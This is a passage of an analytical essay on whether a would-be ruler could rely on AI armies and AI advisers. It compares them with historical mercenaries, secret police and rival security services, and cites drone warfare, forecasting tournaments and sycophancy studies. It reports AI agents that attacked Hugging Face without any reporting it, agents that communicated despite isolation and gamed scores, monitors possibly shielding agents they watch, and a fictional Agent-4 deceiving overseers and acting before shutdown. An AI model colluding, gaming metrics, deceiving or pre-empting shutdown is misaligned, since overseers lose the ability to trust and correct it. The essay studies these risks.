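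Machiavelli considered troops borrowed from another ruler even more dangerous than mercenaries. He writes in *The Prince* that a ruler who uses them is ruined if they lose, and "winning, one is their captive". Mercenaries need time to turn on a prince because they come from many places and serve under a commander he has chosen, whereas borrowed troops arrive united and already obey someone else. A robot army that runs one company's model is more like borrowed troops, since its units share their training and the company may have kept some control over them.

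### The officers at the bottom of the class

Secret police have to spy on, torture and sometimes kill people, and many capable officials would rather do something else. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel studied who took this work in Argentina between 1975 and 1983. They compiled the career records of all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the country's military academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the unit at the centre of the military regime's kidnappings and killings.

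An otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5 percent chance of serving in the battalion if he had graduated at the top of his class, and a 9 percent chance if he had graduated at the bottom. Scharpf and Gläßel explain this by the army's promotion system, which forced officers to retire if they were repeatedly passed over for promotion. Weak graduates seldom got the advanced training they needed for senior posts, so they could save their careers by taking on unpleasant work. Officers who served in the battalion stayed in the army about 16 months longer than similar officers who did not, and retired at higher ranks. The regime also tended to put the weakest graduates in the department that carried out the kidnappings.

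The regime controlled the only career these men had left, so it did not have to trust their convictions. The evidence for this mechanism is less direct than the evidence for the pattern, however. Officers could state which unit they wanted to join, but the general staff decided, so the records don't show how much of the pattern came from officers' ambitions and how much from their superiors' choices. Even among officers at the bottom of the class, about nine in ten never joined.

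This method also had drawbacks. Scharpf and Gläßel suggest that poorly qualified agents lack the skill to pick out a regime's real enemies, so more bystanders suffer. In *The Secret Police Playbook*, an essay about their 2026 book on the subject, they add that an officer whose career is about to end can try to prove his loyalty as an enforcer, or he can conspire to remove the leaders who are pushing him out. Argentina's army, which had a strict promotion system, carried out both mass repression and repeated coups.

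### Neighbours with grudges

The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret political police, relied heavily on people it had not recruited. According to Mallmann's *Social Penetration and Police Action*, it had one officer for every 25,000 people in Prussia in 1935. That year, its Düsseldorf office complained that a chronic lack of resources made successful work almost impossible. At the start of 1944 it had about 31,000 officers, but they were spread across most of occupied Europe.

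Ordinary people made up for some of the shortage by denouncing one another. Mallmann cites regional studies in which 55 to 80 percent of charges for certain offences began with a private denunciation. These offences included critical remarks about the regime, listening to foreign radio and forbidden relationships with Jews or foreign workers, which a few officers could hardly have observed themselves.

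The share was lower across the Gestapo's work as a whole. Mann (1979), in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, sampled 825 cases from the surviving Düsseldorf files. Denunciations from the public started 26 percent of them, more than any other source, while the Gestapo's own observations and paid informers started 15 percent. Mann thought denunciations actually started at least a third of cases, because many tips reached the Gestapo through party officials or appeared in its files without a named source.

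Only a minority of the denouncers seem to have acted from devotion to the regime. Mann found that 37 percent were trying to settle a private quarrel, 24 percent were politically loyal, and the rest had no clear motive. In July 1935, a caller told the Düsseldorf Gestapo that a building worker was hiding a communist leaflet. Officers found it in the man's sofa and arrested him and his wife. The next day, another call revealed that the first caller had planted it. He was the wife's lover and had wanted her husband arrested, but had not expected the police to take her as well. In another case, the director of a metals institute accused an engineer of treason during a patent dispute.

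Handling these tips took up officers' time, and some of the accusations were false. In *The Gestapo*, a review of a book by Frank McDonough, Gellately (2015) writes that Hitler himself complained that Germany was becoming a land of denouncers, but that the Nazis eventually decided too many tips were better than too few. The regime could tolerate the excess because a wrongful arrest did it little harm.

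Dörner (2001), in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation*, warns historians against concluding that most Germans were informers. Police files contain only the remarks that somebody reported. In 1937 the Gestapo recorded 17,168 reports under the law against malicious remarks, and Dörner thinks hundreds of thousands of punishable remarks went unreported. The regime didn't need a majority of people to inform in order to discourage such remarks. If one person in twenty would report a joke about Hitler, a workplace of thirty people has about a 79 percent chance of including at least one who would. Everyone there has reason to keep quiet, even though nearly all of their colleagues wouldn't report them.

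### Officials who did too much

Stalin's security police pushed to do more than they were first ordered to do. Paul Gregory's *Terror by Quota* (2009) examines how Stalin managed them with numerical limits on arrests and executions because he could not check individual cases. In July 1937, Order 00447 set initial limits of roughly 270,000 people, of whom about 75,000 were to be executed. Regional chiefs then asked for higher limits, and Moscow usually agreed. By the time the campaign ended in November 1938, tribunals had sentenced about 767,000 people under the order and had about 387,000 of them shot, about five times the original limit for executions.

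A regional chief had little to gain from accuracy. If he arrested too few people, his superiors might accuse him of protecting enemies, but if he arrested innocent people, he could usually make them confess. Stalin got the mass terror he had ordered, and he could restrain it when he chose. But the reports he received about conspiracies consisted largely of confessions that his own demand for results had produced. He eventually replaced Nikolai Yezhov, who had run the campaign, and had him shot.

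Numerical targets can make officials work hard for a ruler whether or not they like him. But they work to meet the target, and the ruler may learn very little about what he was trying to measure.

### Rival services and their price

How a ruler organizes his security services depends on whom he fears. In the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Author Q&A*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens discusses her book *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, which is based on archives and more than 140 interviews. She explains that a dictator who mainly fears a coup tends to create several competing services and staff them from a narrow social group, while one who mainly fears a popular uprising tends to create a single service with broader membership.

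A ruler who splits his security services into competing agencies makes them harder to turn against him, but also less useful against everyone else. Greitens finds that competing services are worse at gathering intelligence and have professional incentives to use violence, so they hurt more people and choose them less carefully. Violence fell in Taiwan during the 1950s but rose steadily in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos. The dictators most afraid of their people used less violence, because their services could identify opponents and deter them early.

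Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) uses data on security forces in 110 countries to study counterbalancing. In her summary for Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she says that presidential guards, militarised police and similar forces make coups less likely to succeed, but also cause resentment in the regular army, which can provoke new coup attempts.

An earlier article by De Bruin, which Hamilton College summarises, used 16 case studies and cross-national data to examine why counterbalancing works. De Bruin found that it worked mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, rather than by splitting soldiers between organisations that could not easily coordinate a plot. She did not find fewer coup attempts where rulers used it. A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, calls for further tests with different measures of counterbalancing.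 The reviewer's own research had left him unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

Counterbalancing can still be worthwhile for a ruler even if it provokes more coup attempts. If it cuts a coup's chance of success from 50 to 30 percent, for example, he is safer overall unless the number of attempts rises by more than two-thirds. But a failed coup can be followed by a civil war, which is worse. De Bruin (2016), in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, notes that about a quarter of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup. There have been far more failed coups than civil wars of this kind, so most failed coups don't lead to one.

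Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, built up a militia called the Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to his army. This gave him some protection for as long as the two forces distrusted each other more than they wanted him gone. In April 2019, the army and the militia removed him together, and four years later they went to war with each other.

### The rulers who make poor examples

People arguing that unreliable servants are good enough are likely to think of rulers like Franco, who died in office. Few would think of Turanshah, whose father's guards killed him within months of his arrival in Egypt, because rulers who fall quickly leave shorter records and seldom become famous as rulers.

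Suppose 100 rulers come to power with guards they can't trust. Forty keep control of their guards and rule for twenty years each, while the guards overthrow the other sixty after two years each. The forty rule for 800 years in total and the sixty for 120. A year picked at random from all these reigns therefore has an 87 percent chance of belonging to a ruler who kept control, even though most of the 100 were overthrown.

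Would-be rulers who never got that far are even easier to miss. Some presumably gave up because they could not find anyone to trust, and others were killed after a recruit reported them. An argument based on successful dictators leaves them out.

The record of mercenaries may be biased the other way, because historians had more to write about when soldiers mutinied than when they took their pay and went home. Machiavelli was also arguing for citizen armies, so he had reason to choose examples of betrayal. These cases show what can happen to a ruler with untrustworthy servants, but neither side can use them to estimate how often it happens.

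### Which devices work on machines

Rulers usually kept unreliable soldiers and officials useful by appealing to their own motives. An AI system may not have those motives, so the modest view may be wrong that a ruler who could manage with unreliable people could also manage with unreliable AI.

| Device | Why it worked on people | Closest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | They wanted money, land or plunder | None, unless the system wants something the ruler can supply |
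| Fear | They wanted to avoid prison and death | Deletion or retraining, which deters only a system that minds |
| Rivalry | A guard would lose his post if the army took over | Systems from different developers, trained to stop one another |
| Hostages | They cared about their families | None known |
| Career dependence | They had no other way to advance | None, unless the system cares about its future role |
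| Overlapping reports | Informers had grudges, ambitions or fears of their own | Activity logs and AI monitors |

Soldiers' pay works differently from the rewards that developers use to train AI. A soldier serves because he expects his wages, and will probably stop if they don't arrive. Training rewards change how a system tends to behave, and the system can go on behaving that way after the rewards end. A ruler who relies on AI therefore doesn't risk a mutiny over unpaid wages, but he also can't end a mutiny by offering the system something unless he knows what its goals are.

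Hostage-taking depends even more clearly on human attachments. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, made regional lords leave their wives and heirs in the capital as hostages. The shogunate relaxed this rule in 1862, when it already had many other troubles, and fell within six years. Nothing suggests that an AI system cares about any person or other system in a way that would let a ruler control it with hostages.

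A ruler could also use rival AI systems to check one another, but would have to find a substitute for human self-interest. The soldiers De Bruin describes resisted coups because they had something to lose. A rival AI system with nothing to lose will resist only if its developers have trained it to, and they have to specify in advance how it should recognise a coup. Models from different developers may also share some of the same errors. Carthage's soldiers needed interpreters to talk to one another, but AI systems may communicate even when they are kept apart, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did.

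Of these devices, reporting carries over to AI most easily. A computer can record everything an AI agent does, and a monitor with no grudge against anyone can read all of it. This would give a ruler far better coverage than the Gestapo had. But the monitor must be willing to report, and none of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face is known to have told a human. If each had independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting the attack, the chance of at least one report would have been more than 99.9 percent, though the agents did not decide independently. A ruler might do better by giving his systems an easy way to reach a human and training them to use it, but he would still need to know that the monitor was not protecting the agents it watched.

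Rulers can also set quotas for AI systems, but AI systems, like officials, can meet a quota without doing the work it was meant to measure. Stalin's police produced confessions because their superiors counted them, and some of OpenAI's agents worked harder at getting a passing score than at the exercise itself. If a ruler judged a surveillance system by how many conspiracies it found, it might report many that did not exist. Retraining the system would be easier than replacing a police force, but the ruler would first have to notice that the reports were false.

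Developers can also copy an AI model exactly, restore an earlier version and partly examine how it works. The Mamluks' owners spent years training boys as soldiers, but had no such way to duplicate the loyal ones, undo disloyalty or check for it. These abilities could make AI more dependable than any hired army, but a would-be ruler who lacks the skill to use them will need technicians, who may want to be paid.

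The ruler would also have an advantage when he no longer needed the AI system, because he could switch it off without warning. Prigozhin, by contrast, knew weeks in advance that he was about to lose control of his army. But a system with goals of its own might expect to be switched off anyway, since AI companies release new models every few months. It would then have the same reason as Prigozhin to act before losing its chance.

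## What autonomous forces would have to do when facing crowds and unforeseen crises

Armed forces used at home may have to guard a television station, clear a peaceful crowd from a square, or decide what to do when half a garrison tries to surrender. These jobs require very different amounts of judgement. Human police and soldiers supply that judgement themselves, but a would-be ruler who replaces them with machines must either build it into the machines or do without it.

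Guarding a building demands the least of autonomous forces. The order can simply be to let nobody through a door without a pass, and a machine can block the way and refer uncertain cases to a human. Fixed automatic defences are already used in war. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russians use AI to plan attacks on cities*, the deputy commander of Ukraine's air force told a parliamentary commission that the air force was introducing AI in automated turrets. But a turret protecting a city from drones can treat nearly everything that approaches as hostile, whereas the people walking up to a parliament on the night of a coup may be legislators, cleaners or journalists. Machines replacing the soldiers at South Korea's National Assembly in December 2024 would have had to hold back nearly two hundred unarmed legislators without killing any of them in front of the cameras.

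Clearing a crowd is harder. Davidson told AXRP that a president's drones were probably "not going to shoot everyone, but going to make them go home." To do that, the drones have to leave people a way out, detect when someone has fallen, and stop pushing before people are crushed against a wall.

### Shooting too soon or not at all

Machines facing a crowd can fail by doing nothing or by using too much force, and a ruler who guards against one error makes the other more likely. Suppose 100 armed machines watch a large protest, and each decides 1,000 times in an evening whether somebody is dangerous enough to shoot. If the machines wrongly decide to shoot in one of every 10,000 of these 100,000 decisions, they will shoot about ten harmless people. For a 95 percent chance of shooting nobody by mistake, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 2 million.

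The ruler could set the machines to shoot only when an attack is almost certain. They would then fail more often to shoot people who were attacking them, and a crowd that noticed this could walk up and tip them over. He could also replace their guns with loudspeakers and tear gas. A machine equipped this way could make ten mistakes in an evening, probably without killing anyone, but it would be less effective against people who have decided to stay.

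Protesters also learn how the machines respond. If the machines spare anyone who lies down, thousands will lie down, and a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others. Human police react less uniformly, and a sergeant who recognizes the trick can change his orders immediately.

### Medics, surrenders and two presidents

No one can write rules in advance for every mix of people that might be in a street. In November 2026, the American company Vals AI found that leading AI systems had flagged civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as targets, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). One comparison gave 14 systems an AI-generated image with two prompts, one describing a realistic scene with wounded people and medics and the other presenting the image as part of a computer game. Mistakes about an artificial image are weak evidence of how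 often weapons software would err in a real street, but a protest that has turned violent would contain the same mix of medics, wounded people and fighters.

Machines that fail to recognise surrender could cause a coup to fail, as well as kill people who have given up. In the earlier example, each of two garrison commanders resisted only if he thought the other was more than 75 percent likely to resist too. If the plotter's machines might fire on units that had surrendered, standing aside could be worth −1 to a commander instead of 1. The threshold would then fall to 50 percent, and commanders whose estimates lay between 50 and 75 percent would have reason to fight instead of waiting in their barracks.

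A machine that obeys one person may handle contradictory orders more easily than one that follows the law. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a law-following AI could act on its prediction of how the Supreme Court's judges would rule if they were trying to be reasonable. A machine loyal to the president wouldn't have to interpret the constitution, but however obedient it is, it fails him if it can't tell which orders are really his. His aides may relay orders he never gave, and his opponents may imitate his voice or arrest him and make him call the machines off.

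### When violence brings more people out

How much excessive force would hurt a ruler depends on how the public and the elite react. Scholars of civil resistance call it backfire when those reactions make a government concede, as Bjork-James (2024) explains in *When Does Lethal Repression Fail?*, a study of Bolivia from 1982 to 2021. In October 2003, Bolivian soldiers killed dozens of people around the city of El Alto during protests over plans to export gas. The protests grew, the vice-president withdrew his support, and within days President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada resigned and left the country.

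Bjork-James argues that repression can backfire even when protesters use what he calls unarmed militancy, meaning forceful, combative tactics that do less damage than armed violence. Some other researchers think it backfires only when protesters stay strictly nonviolent. If Bjork-James is right, a ruler whose machines kill people can't assume he will avoid a backlash just because a few protesters threw stones.

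*Organization, Repression and the Violent Escalation and De-Escalation of Nonviolent Protest* (Larsen, 2020) suggests that the crowd's behaviour still matters. It used ordinary least squares regression on protest events in Africa and Asia between 2010 and 2018, broken down by place and time. Government repression of nonviolent protest tended to precede escalation to violence, while repression of violent protest tended to precede a switch to nonviolent methods. The pattern may not be entirely causal, since police may crack down early on protests they expect to turn violent. Larsen also measured whether protesters used violence, whereas Bjork-James was interested in whether governments gave way, so both findings can hold. But if Larsen's pattern is causal, machines that cannot tell a peaceful march from a riot would turn some peaceful marches violent by repressing them.

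The kind of repression matters too. *The repression–dissent nexus* uses an agent-based model, which simulates many individuals who each follow simple rules, based here on interviews with dissidents and psychological research on emotions. It compares four ways a state can respond to a protest: violence, street blockages, curfews and cutting off Facebook. All four reduced dissent in the short term, and the nonviolent measures could reduce it most. In the long term they tended to increase dissent, especially state violence. These results depend on the model's assumptions. Still, blocking a street is similar to guarding a door, so the measures that worked best at first are also among those that need the least judgement from a machine.

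The broader evidence on repression is mixed. Repeated beatings and rubber bullets can gradually make protests less frequent, but repressing a large movement increases mobilisation on average. The increase is greater when the movement wants to change the regime, as a movement against a would-be ruler would.

Whether killing protesters shrinks or enlarges a crowd can depend on how a fairly small share of residents react. Suppose 20,000 people protest in a city of a million, and the machines kill several of them. If the killings frighten 30 percent of the protesters into staying home the next day, the crowd shrinks to 14,000. But if they also bring out one in a hundred of the other 980,000 residents, it grows to nearly 24,000.

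A ruler with enough automation might not need to care about losing people's support. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson describes robots brutally suppressing protesters and other machines replacing anyone who goes on strike. The vice-president's defection hurt Sánchez de Lozada because he needed other politicians, but a ruler who needed nobody could ignore both strikes and resignations. He would need machines that can run much of an economy as well as machines that can disperse crowds. Until he has both, excessive force can still drive away the people he depends on.

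### What the machines were doing in late 2026

The closest field evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where most of the machines still have a human operator. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) distinguishes remotely piloted drones, which a person controls throughout, from AI-assisted systems, which may track a target or recommend an attack but leave the decision to fire to a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects its target and applies force to it without further human intervention after someone activates it.

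AI assistance is now routine in Ukraine. An operator picks a target, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds so the attack can continue if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. But Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* adds that, according to the ministry, a human still decides whether to use the technology. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* describes the ministry's trials, in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it.

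Weapons that choose their own targets are rarer. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), by a specialist in weapons technology, reports that drones with AI functions seem to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have used, though nobody has reliable numbers. Russia's V2U drone can apparently find and attack targets without an operator. Variants Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment an operator would need.

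On July 6, 2026, Russian operators sent about six small drones with no radio link towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One drone's software picked a target, probably the propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Salon's writer considers the drone less autonomous than the V2U, because people chose the petrol station and the software chose only the final aim point.

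Ukraine's unmanned ground vehicles completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January, and the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that the vast majority were simple supply runs. The ministry took the figure from a system that rewards units for successful missions, so we can't tell from it how many failed. Earlier in the year, Ukraine had contracted for more than 22,000 of these vehicles and still needed trained people to operate them, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

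UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reported in December that Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute had told the BBC automatic target recognition still produces a significant number of errors. An expert in another UNN article, *Without GPS and constant communication*, expects operators to stay in the short and medium term because a fault during a long flight could turn a drone against its own side or against civilians.

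### Why a battlefield is a poor rehearsal

An attack drone does one job and usually destroys itself in the process. It can look for one type of target, such as tanks, and if it misses, the army sends another drone. It never has to make an arrest or decide what to do with someone who stops running. The success rates armies accept for such drones would be disastrous in a machine facing a crowd for six hours.

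Policing is easier than combat in one respect, because a government facing unarmed citizens in its own capital will usually have working radio links. Along the front, both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many remotely controlled drones fail before they reach a target, which is a large part of the reason for giving them autonomy. With working links, a government can leave the difficult decisions to remote operators and use much less capable machines, provided that the operators are willing to make the decisions it wants. If part of the army resisted and began jamming, the government would then need autonomous machines.

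International law will not settle the matter soon. In November 2026, a Geneva conference of states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules. The convention covers armed conflict but excludes riots and similar internal disturbances, so even a binding protocol might not restrain a president who used autonomous weapons against protesters.

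### Hundreds of systems and one ruler

Davidson expects a robot army to consist of hundreds of specialised systems, and he told AXRP that picturing it as identical soldiers is a simplification. An AI company would struggle to bring these systems under its control in secret, and they would also interact in complicated ways.

A president who openly demands obedience does not need secrecy, but he still has to make his autonomous systems work together in a situation nobody has rehearsed. Two hundred systems form 19,900 pairs. Even if only 1 percent interact, there are about 200 connections where one system could misread another. A camera drone might label a column of loyal police as rioters, and a ground robot that had passed every test on its own would then attack them.

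Davidson's point supports the demanding view if the ruler needs most of the force. But a military coup might require only the systems in the capital, which could be a few dozen. Militaries are also making their equipment easier to control from one place. The US Air Force has separated the software that flies its new uncrewed jets from the aircraft so that it can load new tactics without rebuilding them. One model, the YFQ-44A, has switched in mid-flight between programs from two companies. The same design would let whoever approves the updates change what many machines do, and perhaps whom they obey, much faster than that person could win over a regiment.

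So having many kinds of military systems protects a country only if control over them is divided too. The variety is not much of a safeguard if one office issues all their updates. Davidson recommends building a consensus that military systems should report to many different people.

### A few people directing many machines

A would-be ruler could also keep a small group of loyal operators to direct many machines, making the difficult decisions themselves and leaving the routine work to the software. Militaries are moving in this direction. In October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave an uncrewed YFQ-44A jet general tactical directions in flight, and the YFQ-44A's software carried them out. In January, Chinese state television showed a swarm of more than 200 drones that a single soldier was supposedly controlling, but nobody has independently verified the claim.

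If one person could direct 200 machines, 100 operators could direct 20,000. Suppose that only one in a hundred members of a 20,000-person force would obey an order to fire on a crowd. A commander who relied on those people would fail. But the 200 who would obey are twice as many as needed to direct 20,000 machines, so a ruler who could identify them could dismiss the rest.

Davidson said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that a "phase shift" comes when AI can fully replace people in the government and the army. Until then, he said, a leader still has to rely on the humans who work with the machines. He is right that a ruler with 100 operators can still lose them, and if ten change their minds together, 2,000 machines stop or are turned against the ruler. But 100 hand-picked people are a weaker check than 20,000 ordinary ones, so the check could weaken long before AI replaces everybody.

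This arrangement lets the machines be less reliable only if they seldom ask for help. Suppose each decision takes an operator 15 seconds. An operator in charge of 200 machines can then attend to each one every 50 minutes, which may be enough on a quiet night when they are guarding ministries. If a crisis makes every machine need a decision once a minute, the same operator can handle only four. The 20,000 machines would then need 5,000 operators, and the ruler would again have to find thousands of people willing to fire on a crowd. With fewer operators, most of the machines would have to wait, or act on their own judgement in the situations where that judgement is worst.

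### Whether fear is enough

Autonomous forces might need less judgement if people were too frightened to test it. Protesters can plead with a conscript or find that they have acquaintances in common, and they may reasonably hope that he won't shoot. They have no such hope with a machine, and one known to be bad at telling medics from gunmen could empty a street faster than a careful one. If so, the ruler could tolerate crude machines because he would rarely have to use them. The short-term effects in the simulation of dissent fit this, as does the point that blocking streets takes little skill.

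But a threat has to look controlled. A coup leader needs other officers to believe that he has already won, and machines that fail in public are evidence that he hasn't. Film of robots shooting an ambulance crew, or standing idle while teenagers climb on them, would reach every garrison within minutes. A single video could move the two commanders from standing aside to fighting. It would only have to convince each man that the other had seen it too, even if neither came to think the coup was wrong.

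Fear is therefore more useful to a ruler who already controls the army, since he can survive a night of bad publicity and has time to repair the machines. Even he has to worry about the long-term anger that killing seems to cause. An officer attempting a coup who has just claimed the whole army's support has less room for error, and might not survive footage of his robots malfunctioning.

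## Whether a would-be ruler can trust an AI adviser

A president can test whether his robots can guard a building by assigning them one and watching how they do. He has no such test for an AI adviser's recommendation to dissolve the legislature in March instead of June, because he will act only once and never learn what would have happened in the other month.

Suppose an AI adviser gives a coup plan an 80 percent chance of success. The would-be ruler thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. Plans given this rating succeed 80 percent of the time if the adviser is good and 60 percent of the time if it is poor. If the plan fails, the probability that the adviser is poor rises only from 50 percent to about 67 percent, and the would-be ruler may go to prison. He would need the results of about thirty such attempts to tell reliably, from results alone, whether the adviser is good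 or poor.

Even if a would-be ruler knew the advice was bad, he might not know why. The adviser may have misjudged the army, may have learned to please whoever is asking, or may want a different outcome. In the AI Futures Project's story, the company head discusses his plan with a copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request, and the more they discuss it, the more convinced he becomes that it might work. Later, some members of the oversight committee consider grabbing more power for themselves. Agent-4, which secretly serves the company head, talks them out of it with advice that sounds cautious and sensible but exaggerates the risks.

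### Why strategy might come late

Davidson told AXRP in 2025 that he expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at persuasion, coding or mathematics. Models train on an enormous number of conversations that show what persuades people, and a computer can score their code and proofs. To learn strategy the same way, a model would need examples that include a situation, an action and the result after a complicated society had reacted. History books contain such examples, but he thought it a stretch to expect a model to extract the lessons from them without special training. Developers might later build that training from historical records, artificial environments and attempts to achieve real-world goals.

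Forecasting is the easiest part of strategy to score, because an event either happens by the deadline or it doesn't. If Davidson is right about feedback, AI should learn to forecast before it learns to plan.

### What forecasting tournaments have measured

AI forecasters have caught up with very good human ones in little more than a year. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions about the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus compares the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of the ten bots that did best on other questions. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better.

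The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, which is too close to zero to show that the humans were better than the bots (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. That comparison is weaker than Metaculus's, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Metaculus's professionals answered the same questions as the AI systems in the same season. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many ForecastBench questions concern weather, sports and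 financial data, where access to data may matter more than judgment. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

These results partly fit Davidson's account. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how start-ups show a bot only the information available before a past event, score its prediction, change its instructions and run it again. But the article attributes much of the improvement to larger general-purpose models. If those models became good at forecasting politics without much special training, they might also become good at planning sooner than Davidson expected.

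### From a forecast to a piece of advice

An adviser has to answer conditional questions, such as what a general will do if the president dismisses his deputy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year before the article appeared, and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, such as whether the general will resign by June. Experts who spoke to the writer thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

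Even a correct answer to a conditional question, such as how likely a coup is if a president dismisses a general, can mislead a ruler. Presidents may tend to dismiss generals when the army is already plotting, so coups could often follow dismissals even if dismissing a general made a coup less likely. The president needs to know how the dismissal itself would change the chance of a coup. Researchers can't rerun history without the dismissal, but they can reload a saved position in a computer game and change one thing, so the institute is testing AI forecasters on the strategy game Freeciv.

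Astral Codex Ten also says that good forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly done badly at predicting the progress of AI itself. They usually start from how often something has happened before, which has been a poor guide here. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. A power grab that relied on AI would have hardly any precedents either. It would also have opponents, who might consult the same models and change their behaviour, whereas a bot's forecast does not affect how many cars Tesla delivers.

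### Models playing leaders

Simulated crises come closer to strategy, because the models must choose actions against an opponent who responds. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed, and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and none ever chose to give in. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that five older models running eight fictional countries also escalated, in ways that were hard to predict.

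The 95 percent figure does not predict what the models would tell a president, because no lives were at stake in the simulations and the models played leaders instead of advising them. The games do suggest that a model can be good at deception and still be bad at judging when to stop. That would be a serious fault in an adviser to a plotter, whose best move may be to call off the attempt while he still can.

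### Advisers that agree

AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues measured it in 11 models. The models endorsed what users had done 50 percent more often than human respondents did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who dealt with a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers more highly, so a ruler who picks the adviser he finds most helpful may pick the one that flatters him most.

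The participants were discussing personal conflicts, and developers have released many models since. Still, a leader's suspicions could grow in much the same way as a private person's. CyberPeace (2026) describes research on "delusional spiraling", in which someone brings a half-formed belief to a chatbot, the chatbot agrees, and the person returns more certain. A president who half suspects his defence minister could go through this cycle daily.

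Flattery can make an adviser's approval much less informative. Suppose 30 percent of the plans a ruler thinks of are good. An honest adviser approves 90 percent of the good plans and 20 percent of the bad ones, so its approval raises the chance that a plan is good from 30 to 66 percent. A flatterer approves 98 percent of the good plans and 80 percent of the bad ones, so its approval raises the chance only to 34 percent. A warning from either adviser lowers the chance to about 5 percent, but the flatterer will seldom give one. If the adviser has aims of its own, its warnings may also be false.

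### What subordinates leave out

Human subordinates flatter rulers too, and they have stronger reasons to than an AI does. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) give the example of the disease-reporting system that China built after the 2003 SARS outbreak. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities did not use the system. They punished a doctor who had reported the infection, and until important local political meetings were over, they kept saying there were no new cases.

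*Juking the Stats* explains why such problems are hard to avoid. A central government that can't afford to audit every local official relies on economic statistics instead, and the officials know this, so they have reason to manipulate the figures. Ordinary people also hide what they think because the ruler punishes those who say it. Rulers can make matters worse by surrounding themselves with loyalists, coming to believe their own propaganda and launching policies nobody has scrutinised. Ben-Ghiat (2026), a historian of authoritarian leaders, calls this "autocratic backfire". *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* concludes that even a rational dictator can end up in an "informational bubble".

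### Whether AI would tell the ruler more

Harari argued in 2018 that AI could make concentrating information in one place, a handicap for twentieth-century dictatorships, a decisive advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace replied that the leader's ideology would shape what the software looked for and how it interpreted the results, so its output would confirm his prejudices. Software trained on arrest records, for instance, would flag the groups that the police already suspected. Democracies have this problem too, but people there can protest about it.

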